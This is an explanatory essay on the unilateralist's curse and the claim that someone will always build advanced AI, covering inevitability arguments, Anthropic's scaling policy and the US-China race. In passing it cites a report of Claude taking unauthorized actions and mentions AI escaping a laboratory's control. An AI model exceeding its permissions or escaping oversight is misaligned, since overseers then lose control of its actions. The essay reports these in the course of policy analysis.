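# The unilateralist's curse and the claim that someone will always build advanced AI

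## Two claims about what happens when many actors can build AI

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful projects to go ahead too often when any one of several actors can carry them out alone and each follows its own estimate of their value. A harmful project goes ahead if just one actor mistakenly judges it worthwhile. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the effect in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and identified it in settings as different as virus research and a surprise party for a sports coach. Companies and governments that can build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position, because each could go ahead without the others' consent and everyone would live with the result.

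People who defend building AI despite its dangers usually draw a different lesson from that position. They hold that if one capable actor declines to build a technology, another will build it, which can be called the many-actors premise. A capable actor here is a company, state or group that could carry out the project alone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, relies on a version of this premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The stronger inevitability claim is that the technology will arrive whatever any particular actor decides. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where the participants came overwhelmingly from the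 technology industry. One of their shared assumptions was that AI is inevitable, and they used it to dismiss a pause.

### Twenty nations and one decision

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the curse with an example from climate engineering. Suppose any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each government studies the question separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1°.

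The twenty governments need not be greedy or reckless. They may all want what is best for the world, and their experts may have no general bias towards action. But no government can directly observe the project's true value, meaning its net benefit to everyone, so some will estimate it too high and others too low. The average of the twenty estimates may be close to the true value, but the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead, and it will tend to be too high. The top estimate tends to rise further as the number of governments grows, an effect that Bostrom and colleagues work out in a simple probability model.

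Whether the twentieth government made a mistake depends on the true value of cooling. If cooling was worth doing, that government benefited the world, and it was lucky that so many nations had the means. The problem arises when a project does net harm. The opposite problem arises when every member has a veto, because one over-pessimistic member can then block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues call both arrangements unilateralist situations. For both, they propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor should act alone less often, by enough to remove the curse.

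Ministers in one of the nineteen governments think cooling would do net harm. An adviser tells them that nineteen other governments have the same equipment and one of them is bound to use it, so their country may as well do the job itself. This is the many-actors premise, and by itself it gives the ministers very little reason to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. On that assumption, a government that expects harm gains nothing by being the one to cause it. The adviser needs a further claim, for instance that this country would spray more carefully than its rivals, or that whoever sprays first would gain some benefit.

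In the AI debate, developers do make the further claim that it matters who builds the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. If that is right, "AI built by us" and "AI built by them" differ in value, and the twenty-nations case leaves out this important difference. If it is wrong, or if the difference between builders is small, the premise that someone will always build advanced AI offers an excuse for building it but no positive reason to.

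### Four meanings of "inevitable"

The adviser also said that some other government was *bound* to spray. People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it is possible in principle, certain eventually, certain soon, or certain whatever we do.

Possibility in principle is the weakest of these, and means that physical law and the available materials permit the thing. In the story, all twenty nations can cool the planet from the start, and nineteen don't. A government has a decision to make only because cooling the planet is possible, so that possibility can hardly settle what the government should decide.

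*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a careful statement of eventual certainty, called the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. The way one pours determines where the piles rise first, but enough sand will fill the whole box. He adds that the conjecture is not a tautology, because a technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. He also distinguishes having a capability from using it, and the nineteen governments show why that distinction is needed.

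Even if the conjecture is true, it includes no date. Bostrom (2009), in a shorter chapter also called *The Future of Humanity*, asks people who doubt that some technology will ever be developed whether they doubt its "ultimate feasibility" or only the timescale, and whether they would still doubt it over two hundred years, or ten thousand. People who believe a technology is inevitable could usefully answer the same question about timescale. *On Inevitability* (2026), which argues against the idea that superintelligent AI must come, points out that everyone will die someday, but nobody treats that as a reason to die today. Similarly, a government that learns that somebody will cool the planet with aerosols by 2200 has learned almost nothing about whether to spray them this spring, though it may have learned that there is time to study how they would affect rainfall.

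The same essay suggests writing "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. Events could at least refute a claim that human-level AI is "5-inevitable", and the claim carries some urgency, though the essay goes on to reject it. But a dated forecast already depends on what people will decide. An observer might be certain that the planet will cool next year because she has seen the twentieth government's orders to its air force. Her certainty gives that government no reason to go ahead, since she is certain only because it has already decided to.

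Ancient philosophers argued over this confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* recounts the "Lazy Argument", according to which a sick person who is fated to recover has no reason to call a doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied by distinguishing simple outcomes, such as a mortal's death, which will happen no matter what the person does, from conjoined outcomes, which happen through what the person does. A patient may be certain to recover, but only because the patient will call a doctor.

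In the example of the twenty nations, the cooling is simple for each of the nineteen governments, because the temperature drops whether or not that government sprays. For the twentieth it is conjoined. That government is the decisive actor, the one whose choice settles the outcome because no other actor would proceed. The cooling is equally predictable to an outsider in both cases, but only the twentieth government can prevent it by acting alone. For all twenty acting together the cooling is conjoined again, since an agreement that held all of them back would prevent it. Whether something is certain "whatever we do" therefore depends on who "we" are. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related objection to technological determinists. Kulveit grants that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but complains that they rule out its ever becoming one.

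Only the last of the four meanings supports the conclusion "so we may as well build it". That conclusion assumes that refusing would change nothing, but refusing can change a great deal even if advanced AI is possible, certain eventually, or certain soon. Even under the last meaning, the outcome has to be fixed in every respect the actor cares about. If one of the nineteen sprays early and brings the cooling forward by ten years, it has changed the date of the cooling, even though it could not have prevented it.

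Arguments that advanced AI is inevitable often shift between meanings of that claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, hold that AI agents able to replace human workers will inevitably come, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them. They accept that bans can cause delay, so they treat only the eventual arrival as certain. The date remains open, and a developer's decision can affect it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, reduces their essay to the advice that if you can't beat them, you might as well join them. That is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation would be very good and that delay is harmful. But their case for hastening AI depends mostly on this second argument. A reader who expected automation to be a disaster could accept everything they write about inevitability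 and conclude that it should come as late as possible.

People also sometimes disagree less than their words suggest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", arguing that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. Karpf denies that AI's course is certain whatever we do, but this leaves open whether powerful AI is possible, or even likely to arrive soon.

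### Who the actors are, and what counts as proceeding

The twenty nations are easy to count, and each faces one yes-or-no decision. AI is messier on both scores.

The most visible actors are companies, especially frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Amodei refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". *On Inevitability* counts two frontier companies in practice, both in the same city, and puts the cost of moving slightly ahead at hundreds of billions of dollars. The two counts may cover different groups, since few organisations can push the frontier forward but more could reach, with some delay, a level that the leaders have already passed.

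States are actors too. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, treats the race as mainly between the United States and China. Politicians often talk about it this way as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A state could run its own project, and it can also permit or forbid its companies' projects, so the number of actors depends on politics. Five American companies are five actors if the US government leaves them alone, but something closer to one if it intervenes. The same problem then arises between countries, as Bostrom and colleagues observe of national laws in general, because the country with the most optimistic view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

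Most open-weight developers are companies, but they differ from companies that only sell access to a model through their own servers. They publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. This means that nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, whereas a company that keeps it on its own servers can. Publication also increases the number of actors, because it gives a capability to people who could never have produced it themselves. Leach records a line from the Senate hearings that the algorithms are "widely published and available to all", which presents this openness as a given even though somebody had to publish them.

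"Proceeding" covers at least four separate acts in AI: training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it to customers, and publishing its weights or the method for making it. A developer can hold back on one and continue with another. Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 set separate limits on three of these acts. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It also limited internal use by introducing a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic has not given up developing AI, however. Amodei still calls stopping or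 pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and advocates pacing, a deliberate slowing of the improvement in capabilities. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had similarly described OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing some releases or pausing some training without stopping.

The many-actors premise can hold for one of these acts and fail for another. Suppose three rivals have a comparable model ready to sell next week, but nobody else could train its successor for a year. "If we don't, someone else will" then fairly describes the release but not the next training run. Bostrom and colleagues notice a similar split with gene drives, a technique for spreading an altered gene through a wild population. A scientist can act alone by releasing the organism or by publishing instructions for making it. Publishing the instructions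 does no direct harm, but it multiplies the number of people who could release the organism. An actor that publishes its methods can similarly help make the many-actors premise true.

### One starting point, opposite conclusions

Suppose one of the twenty governments has finished its study and leans slightly towards spraying. Two advisers draw opposite conclusions from the fact that nineteen other governments could also spray. One says that somebody will do it, so the government should go ahead. The other says that if none of the others wants to do it, the government has probably misjudged and should hold back.

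Bostrom and colleagues use the curse to argue for restraint, but it also seems to support the adviser who wants to go ahead. The more governments there are, the more likely it is that one of them will overestimate the benefits and act. Anyone who accepts this appears to have conceded that somebody will probably proceed.

The two advisers disagree because they make different assumptions about the other nineteen governments. The adviser in favour of spraying assumes that at least one of them has already decided to spray, in which case this government's decision has no effect on whether the planet cools. The adviser against assumes that nobody else will act. The decision matters only in that second case, where nineteen separate studies have come out against spraying. Bostrom and colleagues recommend reasoning as if the second case holds. A government will seldom know which case it is in, but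 it loses little by being cautious in either if it believes that it matters little who sprays. If it believes that a rival would do the job far worse, caution could lead to a much worse outcome, and the question is then how likely it is that such a rival exists and will act.

The two claims also differ on motives. The unilateralist's curse would operate even among twenty perfectly public-spirited governments. Defenders of the claim that someone will always build advanced AI usually explain it by money or power, so a change in incentives might weaken that claim without reducing the curse.

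The premise can also do damage without the curse. AI Impacts, a research group, warns against presuming that the other players are "immovably committed" to winning, because doing so becomes a reason to give up on coordinating with them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if countries such as China are not planning to build human-level AI rapidly, others have no urgent need to race. Suppose all twenty governments privately judge cooling to be harmful, but each is convinced that one of the others will spray and do it badly. All twenty might then spray, even though none overestimated the benefits of cooling, because each overestimated how determined the others were to spray.

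## The case that some actor will always proceed

People who expect a rival to go ahead usually have reasons for expecting it. No single author sets out all of these reasons in order, but several recent writings together give the inevitability claim this form:

1. The technology is feasible. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, compares AI developers with the scientists who built the atomic bomb, and concludes that if superintelligent AI is feasible, it is "extremely likely" that somebody will build it.
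2. Its rewards are large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Barnett and colleagues warn that any nation that declines to adopt AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world".
3. Several actors can build it. Amodei refers to "a sizable number" of them.
4. These actors disagree about the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes the admission that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.
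5. No authority binds them all. Anthropic (2026), announcing that policy, wrote that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly".
6. So someone proceeds. Barnett and colleagues conclude that "transformative technologies will be developed anyway".

### The evidence for the steps

Simultaneous invention is the best historical evidence that several actors can usually build the same thing. Barnett and colleagues, who published their essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, give several examples. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett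 and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had Héroult's process. But nobody asked either man to hold back, and neither had much reason to. Their case shows that one inventor seldom determines whether an invention gets made when many people want it, but it is weaker evidence about inventions that people fear. Barnett and colleagues do consider technologies that governments tried to restrict, and they narrow their claim to say that restriction fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it.

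Large rewards are not enough to ensure that some actor will proceed. The rewards also have to come quickly and go mainly to whoever proceeds. A country that waits can still buy a cure that another country discovers, but it can't count on sharing a rival's military advantage. The medical benefits Amodei describes are a good reason for humanity to want AI, but a weaker reason to expect that no country would agree to wait for it.

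People disagree about how large the risk is. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to that outcome for at least three years.

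Hubinger and Decker could both be right, since a decade is longer than three years. The practical disagreement is about what to do now. Decker thinks developers who pause today will regret wasting their lead on models that did not warrant a pause. Amodei also opposes a stop, but he thinks AI has reached the "most treacherous stretch" of its development and that companies must slow down.

More testing may not soon settle how risky a model is. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that they carry a low risk of helping someone make a weapon. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, and by the time slower laboratory trials finish, more powerful models have come out. Two companies could look at the same results and, in good faith, make opposite decisions about whether to proceed.

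No authority currently binds every AI developer, but governments could change that. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but these rules don't create a power to halt all developers. Early in 2026, Amodei observed in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. By November he was proposing laws to govern the pace of development, which would make little sense if he thought the lack of a binding authority was permanent.

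### What Bostrom's conjecture adds

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture supports the argument's conclusion over the very long run. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

The condition concerns research in general. A worldwide ban on AI research would leave physics, neuroscience and chip design going, so the condition would still be met, and the conjecture would still predict that humanity eventually gets whatever important basic capabilities AI could provide. Bostrom describes two ways a neglected capability might arrive. Researchers might reach it indirectly through some other technology, or general progress in instruments and understanding might make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.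 If he is right, a selective ban can't hold forever unless research as a whole ends.

The conjecture doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order, and funding one line of research over another can bring some of them sooner. Bostrom adds that the results of obtaining every capability may depend on that order, as well as on laws, culture, individual choices and chance. For example, the outcome could be far better if researchers learn to control superhuman AI before anyone builds it than if they learn afterwards, though the conjecture would hold either way.

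Barnett and colleagues make the bolder claim that the choices people make now will barely affect which technologies arrive, or even the order in which they arrive. Their main argument is that inventions depend on earlier inventions, as telescopes depend on ground lenses. This fixes part of the order, but not whether telescopes come before or after printing presses, because neither depends on the other. Barnett and colleagues would answer that economic incentives settle the rest, but taxes, subsidies and laws change those incentives. Drago disagrees with them and holds that people can deliberately develop some technologies ahead of others. Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with this view.

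### The added step: it matters who builds first

Someone who accepts all six steps has a forecast, but no reason yet to join in. Defenders of building AI supply that reason with one more step:

7. It matters who builds it first.

Amodei relies on this step in his November 2026 statement that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: we must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. These reasons support "undesirable" much better than "infeasible". The benefits and the prospect of safety are reasons not to want a pause, and the point about authoritarian states assumes that those states would continue.

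Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible. Some of its rivals would presumably continue in that case, so even for Amodei, the expectation that others will proceed is not enough to justify building AI. His case also depends on the belief that Anthropic can build it safely, and a reader who doubts this can accept the inevitability argument and still think that Anthropic should stop.

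Amodei thinks it matters which American company builds advanced AI, partly because safety depends on how carefully a company trains its models and tests its safeguards, and on whether it holds back when something looks wrong. He also thinks a careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice.

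This is a better argument for being in the industry than for leading it. Amodei says the effect is stronger for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a company that leads for the sake of safety causes some of the harm it wants to prevent.

Decker gives a more direct argument for staying in front, in a dispute over whether companies should stop unilaterally. He says safety is expensive because a company has to pay for more monitoring during training and delay when a risky situation comes up. It can do both only if it has a lead over the trailing companies and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up and the industry would take on riskier strategies. Mechanize sponsored his post, though he writes that his views are independent of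 the sponsorship.

Decker's argument depends on the leading companies being the more careful ones and eventually giving up some of their lead to improve safety. Yet he also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend, so a pause would be permanent. If so, it is hard to see when a company should use its lead for a long pause. His position makes more sense as a case for many short delays, each in response to a particular problem.

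### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic had already used a similar argument to change its own rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates the plans it means to carry out whatever other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

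The policy document attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a group can get a good result only if its members act together. The total risk depends on every developer. If one paused to add safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but judged it likely enough to prepare for by giving up the commitment.

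In its announcement, Anthropic gives three more practical reasons. It says that uncertainty about whether models had crossed the policy's thresholds weakened the public case for action, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that a single company would find the strictest requirements very hard to meet. Its example of such a requirement is a security standard from the research organisation RAND, designed to stop top-priority attacks by the most capable state hackers. RAND called the standard "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to meet it.

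Even if Anthropic were the only AI company in the world, it might be unable to meet RAND's standard, and a strict commitment would then have required a long pause. Competition matters only to Anthropic's claim that such a pause would make the world less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive made this point more bluntly to *Time*, saying it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

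In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. This is a form of conditional pause, a halt by one developer that ends if others do not follow. Anthropic would be the decisive actor in this situation, at least for a while, so it could not justify proceeding by saying that someone else would proceed anyway.

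In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

The appendix includes no promise to delay in the intermediate case, where several companies have comparable models and at least one of them is careless. This is the case that the six steps lead to. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic expects to lack often, so it is free to continue when it is unsure about its rivals. It may still choose to hold back, as it did when it voluntarily delayed a training run in November, but the policy doesn't require it to.

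### How dangerous would a Chinese lead be?

The race to the top and Anthropic's policy both concern rival companies, but when Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, he is thinking mainly of China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his September warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei argued that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he argued, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

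Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, and a lead in September might disappear in October. To turn a better model into drones, somebody also has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the battlefield. Bauschard wants to see a specific gap in capability, such as cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor counter, before he accepts that a lead would be decisive.

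He adds that racing could provoke a conflict. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to an overwhelming advantage, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before it was too late, even if American officials saw their lead as a safety margin.

The best reply comes from Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and work much faster than people do. He then asks whether a dictator who controlled this country could gain dominant power over the world. In a related question, he lists superior weapons, cyber operations, influence operations and manufacturing as ways such a country might dominate.

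This explains fairly well what the lead would be in, since AI of this kind could improve weapons, manufacturing and everything else on the list. But the thought experiment only assumes the size and duration of the lead, because it puts the country of geniuses in one place and gives nobody else one. If China reached that level three months before the United States, it would have to turn its research into factories and weapons within those three months. Amodei could reply that small leads may grow, because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. That makes a decisive lead more plausible, but he would still have to show that the advantage would grow faster than the other side could copy it or catch up.

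Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. The accusation is only partly fair, because Amodei fears that Chinese projects will either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate. But the first fear gives the two countries a common interest, since an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten China too.

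One can also take the danger of a Chinese lead seriously and still want a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rejects Amodei's claim that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland accepts that it matters who builds first, but he would use negotiations to find out whether China is determined to proceed.

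Amodei's own position also leaves room to slow down. By Bauschard's account, he holds that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. That limits how much they can slow down, but it isn't a reason to go as fast as possible. It also doesn't help one American company justify racing another, because if the worry is that China will build advanced AI first, it makes little difference whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead.

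## The unilateralist's curse and the case for restraint

If developers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, somebody will probably build it. Bostrom and colleagues start from the same kind of disagreement but conclude that an actor about to go ahead should doubt its own judgment. Their argument is a short piece of probability theory whose assumptions only partly fit the AI industry.

### How the chance of a mistake grows

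Suppose again that each of twenty governments could cool the planet, and that cooling would do net harm, so the project's true value, V*, is negative. Each government sees only its own estimate, which equals V* plus an error independent of the others' errors, and sprays if that estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues call such actors naive because they take their own estimates at face value.

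If V* is −1, a government sprays by mistake when its error is greater than 1. More generally, the error has to be greater than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is x or less. The probability that one government makes the mistake is then:

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The planet escapes only if every government avoids the mistake. One government avoids it with probability 1 − p, and N governments with independent errors all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them sprays is therefore:

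P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

To get numbers, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of the errors then lie between −1 and 1. When V* is −1, a single government wrongly decides to spray about one time in six. The risk rises quickly as more governments gain the ability to spray:

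| Actors able to proceed (N) | Chance that at least one proceeds (V* = −1) | Highest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29.2% | −0.44 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | 0.87 |

A typical government's estimate is −1 in every row, and only the highest estimate changes. Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance of a mistake passes 50% with four actors, but the exact figure for four is slightly under 50%, and it takes a fifth to pass it. The first few additional actors raise the risk most. Going from one actor to five adds 42 percentage points, while going from ten to twenty adds fewer than 15.

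The risk also depends on how harmful the project is compared with the size of the errors. With five governments, the chance that somebody sprays is 84% if V* is −0.5, but only 11% if it is −2. Even with twenty governments, a project worth −3 would go ahead less than 3% of the time. The curse is therefore mostly a problem for projects that are bad but not obviously bad. If the errors doubled, however, a project worth −2 would be as likely to go ahead as one worth −1 was before. Errors about AI may well be large, since informed people differ so widely about the danger that even a very harmful project could look worthwhile to somebody.

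In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove that P, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead with the project, rises towards 1 as the number of actors grows. This holds unless the actors' errors in judging the project have a maximum size and the project is so harmful that even the largest error could not make it look good.

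When a project is good, by contrast, having many actors helps, because the world loses the benefit only if all of them decline. If V* is +1, a single government wrongly declines 15.9% of the time, but five governments all decline only about once in ten thousand cases. Any remedy that makes every actor more cautious weakens this protection against missing a good project.

### Auctions and juries

Economists knew a version of this problem, called the winner's curse, before Bostrom and colleagues wrote about it. Suppose several companies bid for a piece of land that would be worth the same to any of them, and each bids what it estimates the land is worth. If the average estimate is about right, the highest bidder has probably paid too much, and the overpayment tends to grow with the number of bidders.

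The two curses differ in what the actors want. A company bidding for land considers its own gain, while a government in the model sprays only if it thinks spraying is good for everyone. They also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A company that overpays for land loses its own money and has a reason to bid more carefully next time. If one government wrongly cools the planet, the other nineteen suffer as well, and that government may not get another chance to decide more carefully.

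Large groups often judge better than individuals, so it can seem odd that adding well-informed, well-meaning actors makes the result worse. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, gives the conditions under which larger groups judge better. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, state that if each juror votes independently and has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

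The five governments in the table satisfy these conditions. Each has an 84.1% chance of correctly judging that cooling is harmful. If they decide by majority vote, they wrongly choose to spray only 3.1% of the time. If each acts alone, the chance that at least one sprays is 57.8%. The governments hold the same opinions in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the group follows its middle estimate or its highest one.

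Dietrich and List find the theorem's conclusion of near certainty unrealistic, because real jurors see the same evidence and can all be misled by it. AI developers also share much of their evidence, so the risk may grow more slowly with their number than the table shows.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the world, so the unilateralist's curse doesn't explain why a company would sell a product it knows is bad for the world. Bostrom and colleagues note in the earlier version that self-interested actors can go wrong in two ways. They may overestimate how much they will profit from a project, or they may correctly see that they will profit while everyone else is harmed. More humility about their estimates helps with the first problem but not the second.

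The model also assumes that errors are as likely to be too low as too high. If the actors tend towards optimism, even a lone actor may launch a very harmful project, though Bostrom and colleagues regard this as a separate problem from the curse. If they tend towards pessimism, the chance of a mistake still grows with their number. Suppose that governments underestimate a project's value by 1 on average. In the V* = −1 case, a lone government would spray 2.3% of the time, but at least one of twenty would do so 37% of the time. The curse could be useful in such a group, because it would offset the members' excessive caution. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this situation is rare.

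AI developers are more likely to be too optimistic about AI than too pessimistic. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors cannot carry out a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. The same is probably true of AI. People who expect it to end badly are less likely to raise billions of dollars to build it, so the organisations that can build it are not a fair sample of informed opinion. If so, even their average estimate of AI's value will tend to be too high.

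For AI, the most important assumption is that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) drops this assumption but keeps the curse's name. It models a winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Suppose a developer thinks it is more likely than its rival to avoid a catastrophe. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more this safety advantage matters, and the smaller the prize the developer needs to justify racing. The developers most worried about catastrophe and a careless rival therefore have the strongest incentive to race.

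This effect differs from the unilateralist's curse, although the paper presents it as a formal version of the curse. In the cooling example, the government with the most favourable view of the project goes ahead, and fear of cooling is no government's reason for spraying. In the AI race, a developer can build the technology because it thinks the technology is terribly dangerous.

The case for building advanced AI before a rival does can depend on the assumption that it matters who builds it. Suppose a developer expects a value of −1 if it builds, −3 if its rival builds first, and zero if nobody does. If it declines and the rival has a probability q of building, its expected value is −3q, so it should build if q is greater than one third. The many-actors premise can therefore determine the right decision. If the value is instead −1 whoever builds, declining gives −q, which is never worse than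 −1, so the premise makes no difference.

But the −1 and −3 are the developer's own estimates, and they can be wrong too. If two developers each believe they are the safer one, at least one is mistaken. A developer that relies on being more careful than its rivals should therefore doubt that comparison as much as it doubts its view of the project, and perhaps more, because it has an obvious motive to think well of itself.

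### What is the project worth if everyone else declines?

In the twenty-nations case, where the value of spraying is the same whoever does it, a government can correct for the curse without consulting the others. Its choice matters only if the other nineteen decline, so it should spray only if cooling still seems worthwhile given its own estimate and nineteen unfavourable ones.

Careful bidders reason the same way in auctions. They bid what they would think the land was worth if they learned that theirs was the highest bid, which is less than their original estimate. Economists call this bid shading.

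Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this requires in a simple case. They suppose that the true values of possible projects also follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so harmful projects are as common as beneficial ones. Each actor proceeds only if its estimate is above some threshold T, and all of them use the same T. The best threshold is the one that gives the largest average, over all possible values V of the project, of:

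V × [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N]

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one actor's estimate passes the threshold, so the formula weights a project's value by how likely it is to go ahead. The best threshold rises from zero with one actor to 0.54 with two and 1 with four.

The two-actor case shows where such a number comes from. A government that estimates a project's value at 0.54 should discount that estimate even before considering the other government, because projects are worth zero on average and a high estimate is partly luck. Errors in this example are as large as the real differences between projects, so it should halve the estimate to 0.27. If it then supposes that the other government has looked at the project and declined, its expectation falls by roughly another 0.27, to zero. If its initial estimate were any lower, the project would look harmful on the same assumption.

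With four actors, a threshold of 1 changes the chance that somebody proceeds as follows:

| True value (V*) | Each acts on any positive estimate | Each requires an estimate above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| −0.5 | 77.1% | 24.2% |
| +0.5 | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| +1 | 99.9% | 93.8% |

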